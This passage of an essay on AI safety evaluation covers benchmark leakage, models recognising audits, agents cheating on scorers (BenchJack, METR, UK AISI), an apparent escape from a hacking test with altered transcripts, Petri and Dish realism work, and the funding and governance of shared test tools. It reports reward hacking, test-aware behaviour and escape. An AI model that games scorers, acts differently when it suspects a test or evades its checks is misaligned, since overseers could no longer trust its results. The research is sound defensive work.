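*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives unusually direct evidence of this in released models. It examined four base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Some models went on to write other questions from the same test, with the answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and even copied a typo in the original. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9%. The researchers then recalculated each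 model's average score over 20 benchmarks, marking every reproduced question wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Average after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The adjustment moves ERNIE from first place to last. This is harsh, because ERNIE could surely have solved some of the questions it had memorised. But the researchers counted only exact matches, so they missed any question a model had memorised in different words.

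Finished models have the same problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark's tasks. All three could reproduce some of the original bug fixes or task descriptions. Google's model did so for one task after seeing only its ID. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

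Models may even learn grading rules that the tasks don't mention. *Benchleaking* ran Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents. An AI judge found that the model stated apparent hidden rules on nine tasks, while its predecessor did so on one. In a separate probe, Kimi listed the vocal ranges that a hidden test required for a piece of choral music. A good music student might guess those ranges, so this example is weak evidence on its own. An earlier audit by Schaeffer and Räuker, which the paper cites, offers stronger evidence. When they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, Kimi kept following the rule.

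There is less evidence about safety tools. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten safety classifiers and reported a 57.2% drop in performance on prompts that didn't come from public benchmarks. It suggested contamination as a possible cause, but those prompts may instead have been harder.

### Recognising a test

A model can suspect a test without having seen its questions before. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked which were tests. Given a random transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified StrongREJECT transcripts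 as tests at least 90% of the time, however the researchers worded the question.

Asking models directly whether they are being tested probably gives an upper limit on awareness, because a model might never consider this unprompted. Counting only the models that mention a test gives a lower limit, since a model can notice a test without saying so. The upper limit may not hold if models answer dishonestly.

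Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers changed models' safety-related behaviour by strengthening or suppressing the internal signals linked to this awareness. So awareness can affect results, though it doesn't always.

It is much less clear how much openness contributes to the problem. A model that has read hundreds of published audit transcripts could plausibly learn their style, but none of these studies separates that effect from other reasons a model might treat a conversation as a test. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to mistake real conversations for tests when they involved harmful requests. Keeping a test secret won't help if a question about poisons is enough to make the model treat the conversation as a test.

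### High scores without the work

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for flaws in the scoring of ten popular agent benchmarks. Their tool, BenchJack, directs an AI agent to read a benchmark's code, find ways to raise the score without doing the tasks, and prove that those ways work. The agent may use only information and actions available to a model during the test. BenchJack found 219 flaws and got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a single task. Typically, the scoring program relied on something that the model being tested could change.

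Real agents cheat less thoroughly than this, and how often they cheat varies widely. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that NIST's AI centre searched its transcripts for signs of cheating. On 40 hacking challenges, it found three cases of GPT-5 looking up a solution online, one of o3 doing so and none among nine other models. But Wang and colleagues cite METR's finding that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited scoring faults in more than 30% of runs. More recently, UK AISI found that all five leading models it tested had tried to cheat in hacking tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

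Hiding the scoring code would probably not prevent much of this, because an agent can discover many of the faults by exploring its workspace. Publishing the code lets other people repair it. Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack repeatedly on four of the better-designed benchmarks, fixing the faults it found each time. The share of tasks it could cheat on fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and to zero on two of the benchmarks. But they used the same tool to find the faults and check the repairs, so a different attacker might still succeed.

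Testers can also read transcripts for signs of cheating. NIST recommends using AI tools for this because spot checks can miss rare behaviour. But even a full transcript isn't always reliable. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's models escaped from a hacking test in July 2026, an independent investigation found that the transcripts had been altered.

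### How Petri 2.0 became more realistic

Anyone can read Petri's seeds, the short instructions that its auditor model uses to stage a scenario. Its developers have tried to keep the tool open while making the scenarios harder for models to recognise.

Some clues that a model is being tested come from the scenario itself. A model that learns it will soon be shut down, and happens to have the means to prevent it, has reason to suspect a test however well the auditor stages it. Other clues come from poor staging, such as a user who behaves implausibly or a tool that gives inconsistent results. Anthropic released version 2.0 in January 2026, mainly to remove this second kind of clue.

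Anthropic rewrote existing seeds to include specific names and places, make opportunities for bad behaviour subtler, and place them later in the conversation. It added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it and sends back any that look unrealistic to be redone. The release also included 70 new seeds.

Anthropic tested the changes on ten models. For Claude models, the median drop in how often they showed signs of recognising a test was 21.7% with the new wording alone, 37.2% with the classifier alone and 47.3% with both. These figures cover only suspicions the models stated. The changes also led several models to take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because some of them missed the better-hidden opportunities. A reader who saw only the scores could mistake this for better behaviour.

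Kissane and colleagues measured realism without relying on the target's statements by showing a judge model an audit and a real conversation and asking it which was real. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit, so 50% would mean that it can't tell them apart. In five scenarios that tempted a model to cheat on a programming task, giving the auditor real system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), tool descriptions and code raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. In a scenario about shutdown, rewriting the seed raised the rate from near zero to 15.0%, and adding the real materials raised it only to 19.3%.

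Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often in the more realistic programming audits as in the less realistic ones. This is mildly reassuring about earlier results, but Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it estimates the chance of being tested as close to zero.

### Running the real software with Dish

Dish, an add-on that Anthropic announced with version 3.0, gives the target a real system prompt and real tools instead of ones the auditor invents. According to Meridian Labs' *Dish*, the target runs inside one of three coding products that customers use (Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI), which supplies the instructions and tools. The auditor talks to the product as a human user would. The tester can also load a real software project, so the target sees real code when it opens a file.

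In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested Dish with 12 coding scenarios and a reworded copy of each. The target model judged which transcripts were real.

| Target | Realism win rate, ordinary Petri | With Dish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 3% |
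| GPT-5.5 | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1% | 3% |

Only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are statistically significant, and the models mentioned being tested about as often as before. Real software removes some clues, but four of the five models could still identify the audit about 97% of the time. Many of the scenarios involved sabotage or an AI trying to escape, which programmers rarely encounter at work.

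A second method, critique refinement, has a copy of the target criticise each of the auditor's planned messages and choose the most realistic version. In a wider set of 149 scenarios, it raised the win rate from 10% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 2% to 7% for Opus 4.8, and fewer suspicions appeared in the models' outputs. The method needs much more computing, and the auditor tends to drift from the seed's instructions. It also lets the target influence its own test. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of collusion but didn't investigate the possibility.

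The more realistic audits also found different behaviour. Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests in ordinary audits but more often went along with harm hidden in routine work. GPT-5.5's scores improved, largely because the new audits lacked the blatant wrongdoing that had led it to take drastic action. So testers can't assume that more realistic audits will reveal more of the same problems.

### Private questions and what they cost

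Dish's default seeds are public, but users can supply their own. A tester can therefore run public code with private questions, as MLCommons does with the hidden prompts in AILuminate. Outsiders then can't check whether the questions are sensible or the expected answers are right. The questions also don't stay entirely private, because anyone who tests a hosted model has to send them to the company that runs it.

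Keeping test questions private blocks only one of the five routes that Angulo and colleagues describe. A model may still have read the documents on which the questions are based, such as the published case reports behind a private set of medical questions. It may also have learned how an event turned out, or practised on many questions of the same pattern, and an agent may find the answer during the test. Angulo and colleagues had two people examine 41 documents that report test results or methods, and none of the documents addressed all five routes.

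Another remedy is to generate new scenarios for each test, as Petri's auditor does. This makes memorised answers less useful, but two models no longer face exactly the same test, and outsiders can't check a scenario until it has been used. Models may also learn to recognise the generator's style. A new question also needs an answer that isn't already public. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to search for an efficient way of sorting 16 inputs but got full marks by reproducing a published solution.

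Testers can also replace prompts regularly. With 1,200 private prompts, a tester could replace the oldest 300 every three months, so that no prompt stays in use for more than a year. Consecutive versions would share 900 prompts, which would help testers tell whether a change in score came from the model or the new prompts. But someone has to keep writing good prompts, and outside reviewers have less time to find bad ones.

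The easiest remedy is a canary string, an unusual piece of text that test writers put in every test file so that developers can find those files and exclude them from training. Everyone can still read the test. But people may copy the questions without the string, and a developer may not look for it. Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data, so they have to trust the developer. OpenAI also recommends protecting published tests with passwords, which blocks automatic collection but makes casual checking harder.

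### Secret tests fail too

The strongest reason not to hide tests is that many contain mistakes. OpenAI's engineers reviewed 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct programs for not using a function name that the task never mentioned. OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but then audited its 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

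Outsiders can find such faults in public tests. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) examined the code of a medical benchmark that reports to agents that they have changed a patient's record, although no code makes the change. The grader marks only the agent's message. The benchmark's paper disclosed this simplification, but a hospital that saw only the score could easily misunderstand it.

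We have no reason to expect secret tests to contain fewer mistakes than published ones, and a secret test with 30% of its questions broken could go on influencing decisions for years. But publishing every question isn't safe either, because even a correct question is little use once a model has memorised the answer. Testers could instead show private questions to a few independent reviewers under a confidentiality agreement. The public would have to trust those reviewers, which is still better than trusting only the people who wrote the test.

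Most parts of a test don't need this protection.

| Part | What publication could give away | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|
| Code that runs the model and keeps logs | Very little | Publish |
| Scoring code | Faults, many of which an agent could find anyway | Publish, and run it where the agent can't change it |
| List of harms and grading rules | Some help in training for the test | Publish, because the score means little without them |
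| Current questions and scenarios | Answers and recognisable clues | Publish a sample and keep the rest private |
| Retired questions and answers | Clues to the style of later ones | Publish |

Testers could also publish a SHA-3 fingerprint of the private questions on the day they run the test. When they retire and release the questions, anyone could recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that the file hasn't changed since the test. Outsiders could then check old results in full, though perhaps a year after the company released the model.

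## Who maintains and controls the shared code

After a safety tool is released, somebody has to keep replacing leaked questions, reviewing the new tests and corrections that volunteers send in, updating the code when companies change how their models accept requests, and fixing the bugs that users report. Somebody also has to retire old versions clearly enough that people stop using them, which didn't happen with Anthropic's archived database servers.

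### The work after release

UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) lists 93 releases of Inspect from 3 January to 26 September 2026, about one every three days. It also excludes some versions of packages that Inspect relies on, including four versions of Click, which handles typed commands. Presumably each excluded version broke something, and a maintainer had to identify that version as the cause.

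The ready-made tests in Inspect Evals have had less support. Arcadia Impact, a nonprofit, has maintained them since January 2025 under contract to UK AISI. In *Inspect Evals*, an appeal for money posted that autumn on the crowdfunding site Manifund, the maintainers reported that they had asked UK AISI to fund the equivalent of three full-time people instead of 1.5. They got 1.2, because UK AISI was short of money and the contract now had to cover VAT. They aimed to answer contributions and bug reports within three days and calculated that doing so reliably would take at least 68 hours of engineering, but they expected to have fewer than 45.

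At that point the collection had more than 90 tests, and its users included the British and American government institutes. The maintainers asked for $50,000 and warned that without it they might have to stop most reviews and bug fixes. The sum was very small for something that governments used in testing, though the maintainers had reason to sound alarmed because they were raising money. Donors gave the full amount, and two of them said a larger funder should take over.

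The appeal also describes how tests become unreliable over time. When Hugging Face released version 4.0.0 of a package that loads test questions, some tests stopped working. Users notice that kind of failure, but other changes can make a test behave differently without anyone noticing. Suppose a company starts to send its model's reasoning and final answer separately, and an unmaintained scorer reads only the reasoning. The test would still produce a percentage, but a developer who ran it before every release and kept all the logs would learn nothing about the model's answers.

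Some users stopped trusting the tests and checked them themselves, so several organisations were repeating work that a shared collection is supposed to save.

### OpenSSL and xz

OpenSSL had gone without proper support for years before Heartbleed and had one full-time developer. Steve Marquess, who handled the project's money, wrote soon after the flaw became public that donations usually came to about $2,000 a year. Selling support and custom programming never brought in more than $1 million a year, but those customers were paying for what they needed themselves. Marquess thought OpenSSL needed at least six full-time people.

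The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts software projects its corporate members share, launched the Core Infrastructure Initiative less than three weeks after Heartbleed was announced. A dozen technology companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, each promised $100,000 a year for at least three years. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and contributed to an outside audit.

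James Walden, a software security researcher, assessed the results in 2020. By the end of 2016, OpenSSL's developers were making three times as many changes a month, had simplified the code, and had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. The publicity also attracted help, so the money wasn't the only cause of the improvement. Walden also concluded that a short list of known flaws may only mean that nobody is looking for them. Similarly, a safety test may have no reported scoring errors only because nobody has looked for any.

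The initiative could only help the projects it chose. A 2022 Linux Foundation and Harvard survey of widely used packages found that in nearly a quarter of those it examined closely, one developer had written more than 80% of the code.

XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux, depended on one maintainer, Lasse Collin. In 2022, people who remain unidentified complained that Collin was too slow. Collin replied that the project was an unpaid hobby and mentioned long-term mental health problems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan, who had been contributing useful work, gradually took over much of the maintenance, including releases. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many Linux servers.

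Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor about five weeks later, after noticing that logins were taking half a second too long. By then it had reached mostly test versions of Linux. Reading the public source code would probably not have exposed it, because Jia Tan had disguised the harmful code as test data and put the instructions that activated it only in the packaged release.

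Lasse Collin gave Jia Tan access to XZ Utils, whereas the LiteLLM attackers had to break in. A second paid maintainer might have made Jia Tan's offer of help less tempting and the releases harder to tamper with.

AI evaluation also relies on a few trusted people. The package registry PyPI lists the account of Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, on 15 packages, including Inspect, Inspect Evals and two add-ons for Petri. Others may share that access, but an attacker who took over such an account could reach many of the organisations that test leading models.

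### Who pays and who decides

Unlike OpenSSL before 2014, the main AI safety tools have well-known backers.

| Tool and type of control | Who pays | Who can change the defaults | What an adopter who disagrees can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect: government institute | Mainly the British government | People UK AISI trusts with its code | Change settings, write an extension or propose a change |
| Petri: nonprofit | Meridian Labs and UK AISI, whose staff work on it | Meridian Labs, working with UK AISI | Write its own seeds or an extension |
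| Model Context Protocol: foundation | Member companies and the maintainers' employers | The maintainers, subject to two people's veto | Submit a formal proposal |
| Promptfoo: AI laboratory | OpenAI | OpenAI | Change settings, or move to another tool |
| Open Secure AI Alliance: industry group | Its members | Each member, for its own tools | Use another member's tool, or join |

The categories overlap. When Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs in May 2026, its announcement counted Inspect among Meridian's tools, although UK AISI publishes Inspect. Anthropic made the change so that people would see Petri's results as neutral, but it didn't say who would pay for Petri afterward. A nonprofit that relied on grants from AI laboratories would still have some reason to please them.

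Some of the people who do the work have very little financial security. In another appeal on Manifund, a contributor to Inspect asks for $10,000 to cover the next month. Meridian had based two of its own packages on this person's code.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has the most detailed published governance rules. Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. According to The Stack, eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each paid $350,000 to join at the highest level. *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (Model Context Protocol, 2025) explains that the foundation's board controls the budget and admits new projects but leaves technical decisions to each project's maintainers.

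No company has a reserved seat among the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol, but its rules let two "lead maintainers" veto any decision and appoint or remove the core maintainers below them. Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to the rules. One, David Soria Parra, co-invented the protocol at Anthropic. The other, Den Delimarsky, also works there, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), which announced his promotion and the arrival of a core maintainer from Amazon.

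Anthropic gave up ownership but kept a good deal of practical influence. When the dispute over how MCP starts programs became public in April 2026, the foundation had held the protocol for four months, but critics were still disputing Anthropic's answer. This continuity has advantages, since the people who know the code best still run it. But a company that wants a safer default has to persuade the lead maintainers, and paying $350,000 doesn't give it a vote on the question.

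OpenAI controls Promptfoo. It announced the purchase in March 2026 without disclosing the price. Investors had valued Promptfoo at $119 million the year before, according to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026). Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that 130,000 developers actively use it each month. They promised that it would stay open source and keep supporting many companies' models.

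Its 23 staff now have a much richer employer than any of the nonprofits could be. But a promise in a blog post doesn't bind OpenAI forever, and OpenAI also said it would build the technology into Frontier, its own platform for AI agents. Without breaking the promise, it could keep the open version working and put the best new features only into Frontier.

### An alliance without the leading laboratories

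Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, days after the Hugging Face break-in. Muncaster (2026) reports in *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* that nearly 40 companies had joined, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* puts membership at more than 120 by 4 August and lists garak and PyRIT among the tools members contribute. Nvidia still runs garak and Microsoft still runs PyRIT, so the alliance promotes tools that it doesn't control.

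On 2 September the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation. Its first joint project, SAFE, is a proposal for companies to report AI incidents confidentially and learn from one another's failures. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) lists reusable tests and reference configurations among the possible results. Any tests or configurations the project produces would also need maintainers.

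Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributed the company's absence to concerns about people turning open-weight models into weapons, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*. The three missing companies do support other shared security work. OpenAI and Anthropic were founding members of the Coalition for Secure AI, an earlier industry group (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium*, 2024). All three were also among the companies that gave $12.5 million for open-source security in March 2026 (Linux Foundation, 2026).

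The alliance also has a political aim. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* urges governments not to impose blanket restrictions on open models. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run such models, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, whether or not it is right. The move to the Linux Foundation makes the alliance less dependent on Nvidia, but many other members also sell AI products or security services.

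### Can a company write a fair test of its own models?

A company can bias a test towards its own models without cheating. Suppose a test has 100 scenarios, some about lying and some about flattery. Company A's model misbehaves in 2% of the lying scenarios and 10% of the flattery scenarios. The rates are reversed for Company B's model.

| Mix of scenarios | A's overall rate | B's overall rate |
|---|---|---|
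| 80 lying, 20 flattery | 3.6% | 8.4% |
| 20 lying, 80 flattery | 8.4% | 3.6% |

If Company A worries most about lying, it will probably write more scenarios about lying and train its models harder not to lie. Its test will then favour its own models, even if every scenario is fair.

Anthropic's newest model had the best overall score in the company's first published results from Petri, which invites the suspicion that Anthropic favours its own models. Crude favouritism is less likely, though, because Claude Opus 3, an older Anthropic model, was one of the two worst on one of the four measures that Anthropic charted. In the second round, which used judge models from three companies, Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models scored about the same. Using outside judges guards against a judge that prefers its maker's models, but it doesn't correct a biased choice of scenarios.

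Promptfoo raises a milder version of the problem. It mostly tests customers' applications rather than ranking models, but customers may well use it to decide which company's model to build on. If OpenAI's engineers develop new attacks mainly against OpenAI's models, they will find and fix those models' weaknesses first. Rivals' models would then look worse on some of those attacks, but they would look better than they should where nobody had thought to write an attack, so even the direction of the bias is hard to predict.

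Defenders of company-built tools reply that anyone can inspect open code and fork it if they dislike what they find. Inspection works well for finding definite mistakes, such as a scorer that rejects bold letters, but less well for judging the mix of scenarios. Anyone can count how many scenarios are about lying, but there is no standard for how many there should be.

### What it costs to fork

The right to fork the code also doesn't mean that many people can afford to. The maintainers of Inspect Evals put the cost of about three full-time staff at £90,000 for three months, or £360,000 a year. A group that forked the whole collection could spend less by copying fixes from the original, but every change it made would make later fixes harder to copy. It would also have to keep up with Inspect's frequent releases. Even with government backing, UK AISI was funding the original at a rate of only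 £212,000 a year.

The two best-known forks of OpenSSL, both from 2014, had strong organisations behind them. Google made BoringSSL for its own products and advises outsiders not to depend on it. The developers of the OpenBSD operating system made LibreSSL and still maintain it. Two Linux distributions, Alpine and Void, switched to LibreSSL but later went back to OpenSSL, largely because keeping other programs compatible with it took so much work.

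A fork can succeed quickly if rich companies need it. In March 2024, the company Redis replaced the open-source licence on its popular database with a more restrictive one. Within days, Amazon, Google and Oracle were backing a fork called Valkey at the Linux Foundation, and Redis brought back an open-source licence the following year. If OpenAI made Promptfoo closed-source, its large corporate users could probably fork it too. A charity using Promptfoo to test a chatbot would depend on them to do so.

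Most disagreements don't require a fork. Petri's users can write their own seeds, and Anthropic says that version 3.0 separated the auditor from the target so that users could modify either one. *A multi agent extension for Petri* describes an add-on to Petri. These options take little work, but they change only what one user runs. Everybody else still gets the original defaults, and published comparisons between models will use them.

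Adopters who care about the defaults may therefore do better to pay for the original and ask for a say in return. Twenty organisations could cover the £360,000 a year that Inspect Evals costs by paying £18,000 each, much less than one engineer's salary. But each can use the code for free, so each will be tempted to let the others pay.
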